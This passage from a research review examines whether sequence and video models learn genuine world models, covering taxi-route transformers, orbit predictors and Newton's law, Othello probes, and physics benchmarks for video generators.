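The reconstruction algorithm counts every illegal turn as evidence of a false street. But a driver with a perfect map who has lost count of the blocks will also try to turn where there is no street. The control with relabelled turns doesn't rule this out, because the route still continues from the right intersection after a relabelled turn. A model that has lost track of its position may continue as if from a different intersection, and the algorithm then has to add a nonexistent street to connect the two.

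Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the same random-walk model to find out which had gone wrong. For each intersection, they averaged the activations over many visits and subtracted the overall average, which gave one direction per intersection. On new rides, the direction that best matched the model's activations was the one for the taxi's true intersection 99.7% of the time.

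They then tested whether the model uses these directions. They chose two intersections that were each one turn from the same destination, but that required different turns to reach it. With the taxi at the first intersection, they edited the activations at one layer to represent the second. In 93% of 200 trials, the model took the turn that was correct from the second intersection, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% when the edit used the directions of random intersections.

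Another edit comes close to testing the update rule, a test that is missing for Othello. Beckmann and colleagues inserted an intersection's direction, gave the model a turn, and checked which of 4,516 intersection directions grew most. The correct next intersection's direction grew most for 76.6% of 8,934 streets and was in the top five for 93.3%. This is good evidence that the model has learned where streets lead as well as where it is. The result is less clear for a smaller random-walk model, which navigates better but had a top-five figure of 39.7%. Beckmann and colleagues suspect the edit is too artificial for that model, since probes could still read the correct next intersection from its activations 81.9% of the time.

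The random-walk model also represents the streets separately from the destination. Beckmann and colleagues found a pair of directions in its activations, which they call a goal compass, that encode the bearing of the destination. When they removed it, more than 99% of turns remained legal, but the share of distant destinations that the model reached fell from 94% to 23%.

The map came out so badly because the pairs used for the reconstruction were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training, so the model was sometimes at least 60 moves into a ride with at least 20 still to go. Such states make up 0.1% of training-type rides and 5.4% of the test, but account for 57.4% of the test rides that left the streets. Beckmann and colleagues trace the errors to overlap between the directions that represent intersections in the model, most of whose variation fits into 244 of the 1,600 available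 dimensions. Late in a long ride, the signal for the true intersection weakens and another intersection's can exceed it, so the model makes a turn that would be legal at the other intersection. Many of these mix-ups are harmless because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions.

The compression test gives a similar result. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes and found that the activations identified the shared intersection correctly after both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed. When they moved the destination further away but kept the routes the same, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167. For this model, then, most pairs failed because the model lost its position somewhere along a long continuation, not because it mistook one junction for two.

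Position errors explain only some of the failures. When Beckmann and colleagues added the correct intersection's direction after every move, compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69 and success under adversarial detours rose from 63% to 72%, but many failures remained. There is good evidence that the model has a sound map and tracks its position unreliably, but that evidence does not show that the map is complete.

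Some of the unreliability came from short training. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained a smaller transformer on the same random walks for six passes instead of one. With random detours at 75% of steps, 85% of its rides were valid, compared with 74% for the original. When they also trained the network to predict its own next internal state from the current one and the turn taken, 95% were valid, and the few errors in the reconstructed map were mostly local. Teoh and colleagues report compression scores of 0.65 and 0.71 for the two networks, but Beckmann and colleagues got only 0.52 and 0.56 when they ran the original test code on the released versions. The improvement on detours is therefore better established than the one on compression.

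The conclusion of Vafa and colleagues holds up for the models trained on efficient routes. Using the method that had worked on random walks, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections in the shortest-paths model and 17.1% in the noisy one. A linear probe recovers the position in both models with over 90% accuracy, but editing the position in the shortest-paths model produced the correct turn in only 27% of trials. Both models have a working goal compass, and steering it changes their heading almost as accurately as in the random-walk model. They learned to head for the destination, as their training routes always did, but did not learn a street map they could use after a detour.

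## Planetary orbits: does a good predictor learn the law of gravity?

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. His laws predicted positions very well but applied only to orbits. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation, *F* = *G*·*m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *F* is the force between two bodies, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The shape of an orbit is fixed in Kepler's laws, as it is in the orrery described earlier, whereas under Newton's law it depends on the masses and on the planet's starting position and speed.

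In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to predict orbits, as Kepler did, also learns the law of gravity that Newton used to explain them. Three of the four researchers had also worked on the taxi study. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions either weekly or every six months. They assigned each coordinate to one of 7,000 bins covering 100 astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is the Earth's distance from the Sun. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the resulting 20 billion tokens.

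The network's predictions account for more than 99.99% of the variation in planets' positions in new solar systems (*R*² > 0.9999). Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error is about a thousandth of the error from repeating the planet's last known position.

### Testing a model by what it learns next

A learner that sees only a few examples has to fill in the rest, and many rules will fit what it has seen. Its inductive bias is the kind of rule it tends to adopt. Vafa and colleagues reason that a model that has learned the states of its domain should favour rules that depend on those states. Their test, the inductive bias probe, is a behavioural test despite its name, because it does not read activations. For Othello it works like this:

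1. The researchers postulate a set of states, here the positions on the board.
2. They make up a small dataset in which the output depends only on the state. They flip a coin for each board, so all move lists that lead to the same board get the same label, 0 or 1.
3. They fine-tune a copy of the model on 100 such examples, which means training it further on them.
4. They record the copy's predictions for other move lists.
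5. They repeat this with 100 datasets, using new coin flips and a fresh copy each time, and check which pairs of inputs keep receiving the same prediction.

No single prediction is right or wrong, since the coin for an unseen board could have landed either way. The test is whether inputs that share a state stay together. If *m*_D(*x*) is the prediction for input *x* after fine-tuning on dataset *D*, the two scores are:

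- R-IB, the inductive bias towards respecting state = the probability that *m*_D(*x*) = *m*_D(*x*′) when *x* and *x*′ lead to the same state
- D-IB, the inductive bias towards distinguishing state = 1 − the probability that *m*_D(*x*) = *m*_D(*x*′) when *x* and *x*′ lead to different states

A model that gives every input the same label gets a perfect R-IB score but doesn't distinguish between any inputs. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

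The states of a solar system are continuous, so two of them are more or less similar rather than the same or different. For such cases, Vafa and colleagues use a more general measure of how well the prediction for one input predicts the prediction for another:

*I*(*x*, *x*′) = −min_h E_D[ℓ(*h*(*m*_D(*x*)), *m*_D(*x*′))]

Here ℓ measures the error, E_D is the average over datasets, and *h* is any permitted conversion of one output into the other. In the orbit experiment, *h* leaves the output unchanged and ℓ is the squared difference, so *I* is high when the two predictions are consistently close across datasets. The researchers also compute *I* for an oracle, a simple predictor that receives the true masses, relative positions and relative velocities. If the model extrapolates from the Newtonian state, its values of *I* should match the oracle's.

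They did not match. After fine-tuning on simple functions of the state, the orbit model often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state. It also did poorly on an easier version of the test with two bodies of similar mass, where the fine-tuning data included two labelled points from every test orbit.

### Forces that follow no formula

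Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to predict the gravitational force on each planet of our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. Many of its predictions were badly wrong. The labels were sufficient in principle, because a method that just looked up the two most similar labelled states predicted the forces well.

To see what rule the model had learned, the researchers fine-tuned it to predict the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They then ran symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits the numbers, on five random samples of its predictions.

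| Sample | Formula recovered for *F* (up to a constant) |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) · 1/(1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19·*m*₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) |
| 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^*m*₂)) |

Three of the five formulas don't include the distance at all. The same search on the oracle's predictions recovered Newton's law every time.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample. Poorly fitting formulas like these are weak evidence for that conclusion, because all five samples came from one fine-tuned network and one test set.

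A search for short formulas returns one even when none fits well, and a new random sample can change which poor fit it returns. The results still show that the predictions follow no simple law.

The comparison with the oracle is also somewhat unfair. A planet's own mass hardly affects its path, so the model could not infer *m*₁ from the positions, whereas the oracle was given it. Vafa and colleagues partly compensated for this by including two labelled points from each test system, which leaves only the distance to vary. In the version with two similar masses, where both bodies visibly move, the recovered formula was still wrong (*m*₁/e^*r*).

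An appendix reports a test of three reasoning models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each model received 450 positions of a planet and ten true force magnitudes, and had to predict the rest. The prompt did not identify the numbers as forces. Across five solar systems, most of the predictions were poor. Newton's law was almost certainly in these models' training text, so the experiment tests, on a small sample, whether they apply it where it is relevant.

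### Boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues ran the probe in two domains with a finite number of states, Othello and a lattice. The lattice is a line of up to five positions on which each token means a step left, a step right or no move. In both domains, the models predict legal moves at least 99.2% of the time. The table gives the probe's scores for some of these models, using a five-position lattice. The LSTM and Mamba-2 are architectures that update an internal state with each token.

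| Model | Lattice R-IB | Lattice D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Transformer, not pretrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2, pretrained | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Pretraining on Othello games made the transformer no more likely to treat identical boards alike, and worse at telling different boards apart. This is surprising because probes on Othello-GPT can recover the board almost perfectly.

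The coin flips may be part of the explanation. Two boards that differ by one disc get unrelated labels, but a network that represents the board disc by disc will have similar activations for both and will tend to give them the same label. That is a reasonable guess, but it lowers the network's D-IB score. R-IB does not have this problem, so the middling R-IB scores are better evidence against the models, though they come from a narrow set of 210 ten-move openings that all lead to one board.

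Pretraining helped a lot on tasks with a more natural rule. When the task was to say which colour had more discs, the pretrained transformer was 95.6% accurate after fine-tuning, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch. Vafa and colleagues report that models with better probe scores did better on three such tasks, with correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 for accuracy. But they print the correlations without a sign, and recalculating them from the published scores gives negative values, meaning that models with a higher ratio of R-IB to 1 − D-IB did worse. The negative correlations are largely due to one untrained network with an extreme ratio. The claim that the probe predicts success on new tasks therefore lacks support.

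The models may group inputs by which moves are legal next rather than by board. Vafa and colleagues calculated D-IB separately for pairs of different boards that allow the same legal moves and pairs that allow different ones. The pretrained transformer scored 0.46 on pairs with the same legal moves and 0.63 on pairs with different ones, and every other architecture also scored lower on the same-move pairs. When they fine-tuned a model to output the board, it often got discs wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged.

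This fits the training objective, which rewards predicting the next move. However, boards with the same legal moves may also be more alike in general. On the five-position lattice, the three middle positions allow the same tokens and are 1.3 steps apart on average, compared with 2.3 for the other pairs. A model that is sometimes off by one step would show the same gap even if it didn't group positions by legal moves.

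### Does fine-tuning damage what it measures?

Fine-tuning changes the network, so a bad result afterwards may be caused by the fine-tuning itself. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated the orbit experiment in *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026), comparing full fine-tuning with a linear probe on the unchanged network. On 50 sets of orbits outside the training distribution, the probe's force predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw positions and 0.05 for the fine-tuned network. Fine-tuning had also made the planet's speed and its distance from the star harder to read from the activations.

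The same group found the opposite error in a simulation of a supernova. The network predicted the explosion badly, and a linear probe detected almost no trace of the internal energy, yet fine-tuning produced energy predictions with a correlation of 0.71. Fine-tuning can therefore hide what a network has learned or teach it something new.

The size of the contrast in the orbit experiment is less certain. Internò and colleagues trained the probe on 10,000 trajectories from the varied pretraining distribution, while every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass. They also chose which layer to probe based on performance on the 50 test sets. The best formula they recovered from the probe's predictions was 0.1/*r*² plus a leftover sine term, which is closer to Newton's law than the formulas of Vafa and colleagues but doesn't match it.

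Vafa and colleagues asked which rules the model uses when it has to learn something new. Being able to read the force from the network also doesn't answer that question, because a network can represent a quantity without using it to form new rules.

### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) accept that the orbit model failed and attribute the failure to its design. One possible cause is the division of each coordinate into 7,000 bins. The network starts with an unrelated list of numbers for each bin and has to learn from data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. Liu and colleagues looked for directions in these lists that track position, and the best had an *R*² of about 0.86. Along these directions, a circular orbit broke up into four fuzzy clouds.

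They argue that a network without a good spatial map cannot compute distances, and so cannot compute a force that depends on distance. They acknowledge that the map could exist in a nonlinear form. Some such map seems likely, because the network could hardly predict positions so accurately if its later layers represented space no better than this.

In small experiments with sine waves, the map improved with more training tokens *D* and fewer bins *V*, with 1 − *R*² ≈ 0.52·*D*^(−1.15)·*V*^1.33. By this formula, keeping the map equally good with twice as many bins takes about 2.2 times as much data.

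The alternative is to give the network the coordinates as continuous numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well than bins. Liu and colleagues found that small errors accumulate when the network predicts from its own predictions, until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training makes the network robust to such errors. With the best noise level, they got better predictions from continuous inputs than from bins for every amount of training data they tried.

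They then varied the context, the number of past positions the network can use. One step of a simulated orbit shows why this matters. A standard formula for the next position is

*r*_next = 2*r* − *r*_prev + *a*·Δ*t*²

where *r* and *r*_prev are the current and previous positions, *a* is the acceleration due to gravity and Δ*t* is the time step. The part 2*r* − *r*_prev repeats the last movement in a straight line, and the rest bends the path towards the star.

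A planet in a circular orbit of radius 1 moves through 0.2 radians per step when *GM* = 1, where *M* is the star's mass, and Δ*t* = 0.2. If it is now at (1, 0), it was at (0.9801, −0.1987) one step earlier.

- Straight-line part: 2·(1, 0) − (0.9801, −0.1987) = (1.0199, 0.1987)
- Gravity: *a* = −*GM*·*r*/|*r*|³ = (−1, 0), so *a*·Δ*t*² = (−0.04, 0)
- Predicted position: (0.9799, 0.1987)
- True position: (0.9801, 0.1987)

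The prediction is off by 0.0399 without gravity and by 0.00013 with it, about 300 times less. A network given only two positions therefore needs something equivalent to the force, but one given 100 positions can instead work out which ellipse the planet is on and continue along it.

The results from the linear probes fit this account. With a context of 2, the probes recovered the force with an *R*² of about 0.999 and the parameters of the ellipse with one of about 0.9. With a context of 100, the figures were about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse. Liu and colleagues call the short-context network Newtonian and the long-context one Keplerian. Networks with intermediate contexts fell between the two.

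### How Newtonian is the Newtonian model?

This evidence also has a weakness. The step formula can be rearranged to give *a* = (*r*_next − 2*r* + *r*_prev)/Δ*t*², so a probe could recover the direction and strength of the pull along each axis from a weighted sum of the network's two inputs and its output, even if the network had no separate variable for force. The total magnitude of the force is not such a weighted sum, so the probes' success in recovering it is stronger evidence.

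It is unclear whether Liu and colleagues' network uses the force that the probes read, because they did not intervene on its activations, as *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) did when steering video models. An experimenter could test this by shifting the activations along the probe's direction to increase the encoded force, then checking whether the next predicted position moves towards the star by the right amount.

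The Keplerian network also predicts better. Liu and colleagues found lower errors with longer contexts, which they attribute to greater robustness to noise. Selecting a network by predictive accuracy would therefore favour the one that fits ellipses. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would do better in situations unlike its training data, but they don't test this. One test would be to knock the planet onto a new orbit halfway through a sequence. The Newtonian network should adapt after two steps because its short context would no longer include the old orbit, while the Keplerian network might fit a single ellipse to both orbits.

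The Newtonian network should do worse in other situations. Every orbit in its training data had *GM* = 1, so nothing in training required it to treat the strength of gravity as contingent. If the star were five per cent heavier, the pull in the worked example would be 0.042 instead of 0.04, but the two input positions could be the same. The network cannot tell these cases apart, so it could not answer Mitchell's question about a heavier Sun. A network with a longer context could in principle infer the star's mass from how sharply the path has curved.

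Liu and colleagues did not repeat the fine-tuning test on their networks either, so it is unknown whether the Newtonian network would learn a force law from a few labels. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on transformers of about the same size as the original, again with 7,000 bins. They fine-tuned each network with 25 force labels per orbit and measured the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces, which is 1 when the directions agree and 0 when they are at right angles.

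The plain network averaged 0.337. A version that used positions relative to the star, and also learned to predict how its internal state for a planet would change, averaged 0.544. The force always points at the star, so a network could score perfectly without learning the inverse-square law. These low scores suggest that the networks still handled basic geometry poorly, which supports Liu and colleagues' concern about the spatial map, though each figure comes from a single pretraining run.

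Christou and colleagues also found that more accurate forecasts don't always obey physical laws more closely. Angular momentum, which depends on a planet's mass, distance and sideways speed, stays constant along a real orbit. Adding a component for the geometry between bodies reduced a network's position error from 0.203 to 0.063 AU², but increased the drift in its predicted orbits' angular momentum from 0.45 to 0.61 on the researchers' scale.

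The researchers then doubled the star's mass without further fine-tuning. The average cosine fell to 0.271 for the plain network and 0.413 for the modified one. But doubling the mass doubles the force at any given position without changing its direction, which is all the cosine measures, so this test cannot show whether either network had learned how gravity depends on mass.

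## Video models: physics in the output and in the activations

The orbit models received the planets' positions as numbers. A video model receives only pixels, so it has to find the objects as well as predict how they will move.

Most current video generators are diffusion models. One network, the autoencoder, compresses each video into a smaller array of numbers called a latent. During training, a second network, a transformer, learns to remove random noise that has been mixed into the latents. To generate a video, the transformer starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, and the autoencoder converts the result into frames. An image-to-video model also receives a first frame and a text prompt. Nothing in the training objective refers to gravity or solidity, so any physics the model learns has to come from the videos.

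### Copying the nearest example

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, trained diffusion models from scratch on videos of a simulated two-dimensional world. Balls moved at constant speed, collided or followed parabolas, and the models had to continue each video from its first few frames. Because the simulation used known physical laws, they could measure how far the generated motion was from the correct motion.

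The predictions were almost perfect for speeds and sizes within the training range but failed outside it, and neither larger models nor more data solved the problem. Results for new combinations of familiar objects were in between. The share of videos that people judged physically abnormal dropped from 67% to 10% when the number of object combinations in training rose from 6 to 60.

Kang and colleagues attribute the failures outside the training range to "case-based" generalisation, meaning that the model imitates the closest training example instead of applying a rule. A model trained only on fast balls tended to speed up a slow one. When the training set also included mirror-image videos, the slow ball sometimes reversed direction.

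To find out what counts as close, they made cues conflict. If every ball in training is red and every square is blue, a blue ball has no exact match, and the model tends to turn it into a blue square. Across several such conflicts, the model prioritised colour, then size, then velocity, then shape. As with the blue cups, two regularities that held throughout training came into conflict. Objects always kept their shape, and blue objects were always square. The model broke the first regularity to preserve the second.

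### A lamp in an earthquake

Kang and colleagues trained their models only on the simulated world. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (November 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues ran a more detailed test on six large generators already trained on ordinary video. They fine-tuned each one on 5,206 rendered videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling that an earthquake shakes sideways. The model receives a first frame and the ceiling's motion, and generates 12 seconds of video. Before fine-tuning, none of the six produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases, so the results mainly show what a pretrained generator can learn from a few thousand examples, rather than what it could already do.

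The lamp in the training videos follows the equation

θ″ + 2*ζω*·θ′ + *ω*²·sin θ = −(*u*″/*L*)·cos θ

where θ is its angle, *u* the position of the ceiling, *L* the pendulum's effective length and *ζ* the damping. The natural frequency *ω* is given by *ω*² = *g*/*L*, where *g* is the strength of gravity.

Li, Wang and colleagues looked for three consequences of this equation and of the rigid rod. The lamp should swing most when the shaking matches its natural frequency. It should stay on a circular arc, and therefore rise at both ends of its swing. And wide swings should take longer than narrow ones, an effect called softening:

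*T* = *T*₀·(1 + θ₀²/16 + …)

Here θ₀ is the largest angle, in radians, and *T*₀ is the period of a very small swing. A one-metre pendulum takes about 2.01 seconds per swing at 10° and 2.15 at 60°, so after 12 seconds the wider swing is about 0.4 of a cycle behind the narrower one. Softening is a hard test because the training videos barely show it. Softening accounts for only 0.74% of the swing's squared displacement.

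All six models reproduced the resonance. Five also reproduced the arc and the softening when given two seconds of a correct swing to continue. The models could have copied the period from that clip, so the researchers replaced it with an artificial swing that ended in the same frame but whose period did not depend on its width. The models still lengthened the period. The ratio of their softening to the true softening, originally between 0.60 and 1.32, fell by only 0.02 to 0.20.

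The results changed when the models received a single frame of a lamp held at 60° and about to be released. Hunyuan and Helios, which had both reproduced the softening after a two-second history, generated lamps that did not swing in any of 40 trials, as if there were no gravity. Only Wan reproduced the softening, and only with three of four random seeds. In the training videos every lamp starts at rest and hangs down, so a still frame at 60° is out of distribution, and a single frame does not show velocity. From 10° and 20°, all six models made the lamp swing in at least 78 of 80 trials. Hunyuan and Helios therefore seem to have learned the law but failed to infer the lamp's state from the single frame.

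A third kind of error arises when the model carries the state forward. The models generate two seconds at a time, and each stretch receives only the previous two seconds of generated frames. Replacing these frames with the true ones removed 61–76% of the horizontal error. Freezing the history at its last frame, which preserves the lamp's position but hides its motion, increased the errors about tenfold.

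The same study also tested the models with conflicting cues. In training, each model received the pendulum's length as a number as well as seeing it in the picture, and the two always agreed. Li, Wang and colleagues then gave every lamp the same number. The periods still followed the lamps' true lengths, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.99. This also held for lengths outside the training range of 0.81–1.51 metres. At 0.70 and 1.76 metres, the lengths implied by Wan's periods had a median error of at most 6.3%. Imitating the closest training example would have produced errors of 14–17%.

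Pretraining probably explains much of the difference from Kang and colleagues' result. Two models trained on the lamp videos without a pretrained generator had about half Wan's error on the validation cases and also learned the softening. But their periods extended beyond the training range in only 14–18 of 36 trials, versus all 36 for Wan. When a scene contained three lamps, these two models merged the lamps into one, because every training video had a single lamp in the middle.

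The researchers also tested counterfactuals by halving, switching or stopping the shaking at six seconds, halfway through the earthquake. The simulator computed the exact outcome for each of the 63 altered versions. Wan followed 60 of them accurately, and SANA, the weakest model, followed 27. In these cases everything needed to predict the outcome was visible or given, whereas the simulators discussed next have to allow for unobserved disturbances.

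Brief events remain difficult to generate. A rocking block should lose speed abruptly each time it hits the floor, but videos from a version of Wan trained on several physical systems showed at most 31% of that loss. The autoencoder alone reproduced the loss fully. An impact occupies very few frames, unlike a smooth swing, which follows the physical law in every frame.

### Asking for lunar gravity

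Every lamp hung in the same gravity, so the experiment can't show whether a model treats the strength of gravity as contingent. In *PhysResponse*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated 20 kinds of household interaction, such as a sliding book that tips a can onto a shelf, and changed gravity, friction or initial speed while holding the other conditions fixed. Gravity ranged from 1.62 m/s², as on the Moon, to 24 m/s². They then gave ten video generators the first frame and a prompt that stated the values.

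The researchers recover gravity from a generated video by tracking the objects, rerunning the simulation with many values of *g*, and keeping the value whose motion fits best. The rest of the scene has to stay fixed because different combinations of gravity and friction can produce the same motion. An object sliding on a table decelerates at *μg*, where *μ* is the friction coefficient, so a deceleration of 2.75 m/s² could come from *μ* = 0.28 under Earth's gravity or *μ* = 0.56 under half that gravity.

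The method had errors of 3.6% for gravity, 1.4% for friction and 1.1% for speed on the correct simulated videos. The lowest errors from any generator were 73.5%, 68.7% and 53.5%, respectively. The generators' figures combine errors in measured values with videos in which the quantity could not be measured, which count as 100% errors, and several of the models produced hardly any movement.

The correlation between the gravity in the prompt and the gravity in the video, which is easier to interpret, was between −0.13 and +0.16 for the ten generators, compared with +0.77 for the simulated videos. In one example, the prompt specified lunar gravity, but the objects in MiniMax-H3's video moved as if *g* were 11.8 m/s², stronger than on Earth.

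The generators may treat gravity as fixed, or they may never have learned to connect a number in a prompt with motion on the screen. Fine-tuning gives some support to the second explanation. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained a version of Wan on 16 of the interaction types and added a component that encodes the prompt's numbers. On the four remaining types, its gravity error fell from 140.3% to between 39.8% and 68.6%, and its speed error from 93.1% to between 13.0% and 16.4%. This is evidence that the model can learn to vary gravity in new arrangements, but the four types used familiar objects and the same range of values as in training, so strengths of gravity outside that range remain untested.

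The study also tests pairs of cases on either side of a threshold. In simulation, a fast book tips the can onto the shelf and a slower one leaves it on the table. A model that always shows the can tipping over gets one case in each pair right but never both. MiniMax-H3 had the highest accuracy on single cases near a threshold, 67.0% with the standard prompts, but got both cases right in only 23.1% of pairs. If its successes were independent, that figure would be roughly 45%, so it probably often generates the same outcome on both sides. The best pair score was 42.1%, from Wan2.2-I2V-A14B with detailed prompts, but some of those prompts described the outcome. Without such descriptions, no model exceeded 12.0%.

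A correct outcome is also weak evidence of correct dynamics, since a can, for example, may fall off a table under almost any gravity. Among 2,385 gravity measurements that could be matched with an event, 929 had a large error in gravity but the right outcome, and 48 had a small error but the wrong outcome.

### What the benchmark scores measure

Physics-IQ, a widely used benchmark, gives each model one score for how closely its videos match recordings of 66 real experiments, each filmed twice from three angles. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) corrected the prompts, removed irrelevant movements from the recordings and changed the scoring. A score of 100 now means the generated video is as close to the first recording as the second recording is. The table gives the scores on the cleaned recordings, averaged over four runs.

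| Model | Original prompts | Improved prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.7 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 31.7 | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | 34.8 | 32.2 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 23.3 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 15.7 | 26.5 |
| P-Video | 23.8 | 25.3 |

Better-worded prompts raised Sora 2's score by almost 11 points, largely because the camera moved less. With the original prompts, Sora 2 had scored 40.6 in a single run in October 2025, compared with 15.7 in April 2026. Neither difference shows a change in what the network has learned about physics. Pixel comparisons, which make up a quarter of the score, can also reward a lack of movement. In tests by Li, Zhang and colleagues, repeating the first frame beat all ten generators on three measures of similarity to the correct video.

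In *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) test relations between quantities within the generated video, so they don't need a reference video. A ball thrown at 45° with speed *v* rises to *H* = *v*²/4*g* and lands at a distance *R* = *v*²/*g*, so *H*/*R* should be 1/4 whatever the speed, the gravity or the scale of the picture. Because gravity cancels out of the ratio, a model can pass this test even if its gravity is entirely wrong.

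Across 40 such tasks, the best of eight models, Seedance 2.5, scored 57.76 out of 100 and the worst scored 18.81. Correct synthetic videos averaged 97.53 on the physical measurements, so the low scores probably aren't mainly due to a faulty measuring method, although it may work less well on generated footage. All eight models scored at least 93 on connected vessels, where the liquid should settle at the same level. Free fall averaged only 26.61. Part of that score is for visual consistency, which all the free-fall videos had, and subtracting it leaves a physical score of at most 17. The easier tasks often involve arrangements that hardly change, while free fall requires the object to be in the right position in every frame.

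The two benchmarks also rank models differently. HunyuanVideo-1.5 is slightly ahead of Wan 2.2 on Physics-IQ Verified, but on Gao and colleagues' benchmark it scores 31.97 to Wan's 35.66. The gaps are too small and the tasks too different for either ranking to show which model has learned more physics.

In *Apple-π*, Yao, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to test separately whether video models can read a scene, select a physical law and apply it. They printed quantities such as mass and speed on the first frame and asked the model to generate a video that ends by showing the right formula from a list of four. VBVR-Wan2.2 scored 0.923 out of 1 for reproducing the printed numbers, 0.001 for the formula and 0.201 for generating the motion. Random guessing would pick the right formula a quarter of the time, so the near-zero score probably reflects trouble with writing an answer inside a video.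 The motion score is better evidence of how well the model applies physical laws. Over all the tasks, the best video model averaged only 0.473.

### Surprise at impossible events

Generating a correct video requires more than recognising an incorrect one. Developmental psychologists test recognition in infants with a method called violation of expectation. An infant watches a toy disappear behind a screen, and the screen lifts to reveal either the toy or an empty space. If infants look longer at the empty space, psychologists infer that the infants expected the toy.

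Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive Physics Understanding Emerges from Self-Supervised Pretraining on Natural Videos*, applied the test to V-JEPA. This network is a video encoder, which converts a video into activations and does not generate frames. In training, it learns to predict the activations for hidden parts of a video from the visible parts. The test takes four steps:

1. The network encodes the first part of a video and predicts the activations for what comes next.
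2. It then encodes the frames that actually follow.
3. The distance between the prediction and the actual activations is its "surprise".
4. The researchers compare the surprise for a possible and an impossible version of the same scene. The network passes if the impossible version has the higher value.

V-JEPA was correct for 98% of pairs on IntPhys, a set of simulated scenes in which objects vanish behind a screen, change shape while hidden, or reappear in the wrong place. On InfLevel, which uses filmed scenes and includes violations of gravity and solidity, it was correct for 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Networks that predict pixels, and language models that answer questions about the video, scored closer to chance.

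The test has an advantage over probing because it measures surprise from the network's own predictions, without a classifier trained on labelled examples of impossible events. The matched pairs ensure that a scene doesn't count as impossible merely because it is complicated. However, the high score covers a narrow set of regularities. V-JEPA seems to predict that hidden objects persist, but it scored close to chance on properties that depend on how objects interact, such as solidity.

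*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) examines where physical information emerges in video encoders. Probes for physical plausibility improve sharply at intermediate depth, in what the researchers call the "Physics Emergence Zone", and get worse again towards the output. Speed is readable from early layers, but direction of motion becomes readable only in this zone. Direction is also spread over many features, so changing it requires intervening on many of them together. A network with a separate variable for each quantity, like a physics engine, would probably not show this pattern.

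### Running a video generator backwards

V-JEPA learns to make predictions about hidden parts of a scene, whereas diffusion models learn to remove noise. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) asked whether diffusion models still develop a signal for physical plausibility.

The first obstacle is that a diffusion model passes through a series of intermediate states only when it generates a video, and the test videos come from elsewhere. Generation follows the equation d*Z*/d*t* = *v*(*Z*, *t*), where *Z* is the latent, *t* runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (a clean video), and *v* is the direction of change that the transformer computes. Esmati and colleagues recover the missing states by reverse sampling, which starts from the clean latent of a test video and takes the steps backwards:

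*Z*_earlier = *Z*_later − Δ*t*·*v*(*Z*_later, *t*_later)

An exact reversal would use the direction at the earlier point, but that point is still unknown, so the method uses the direction at the later point. For example, suppose *Z* is a single number and *v* = *Z*. A forward step of 0.1 takes 1 to 1.1, but the backward step takes 1.1 to 0.99, an error of 0.01. With a step of 0.01, the error is 0.0001. Covering the same distance then takes ten times as many steps, so the total error falls about tenfold.

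The researchers ran three generators backwards on videos from IntPhys and InfLevel, using 100 steps. At each transformer block, they averaged the activations over the whole video and trained a linear probe to classify the video as possible or impossible. They trained the probes on 60% of the videos and tested them on the rest.

Probes on the smallest generator, WAN-1.3B, averaged 81.27% across the two benchmarks at the halfway point between noise and the clean video. The same procedure gave 71.36% for V-JEPA 2 ViT-L, a version of V-JEPA's successor. All three generators outperformed all four encoders in the comparison. WAN's best single block reached 88.90%. In all three generators, the probes did best on blocks at intermediate to late depth (block 22 of 30 in WAN), much as in the video encoders.

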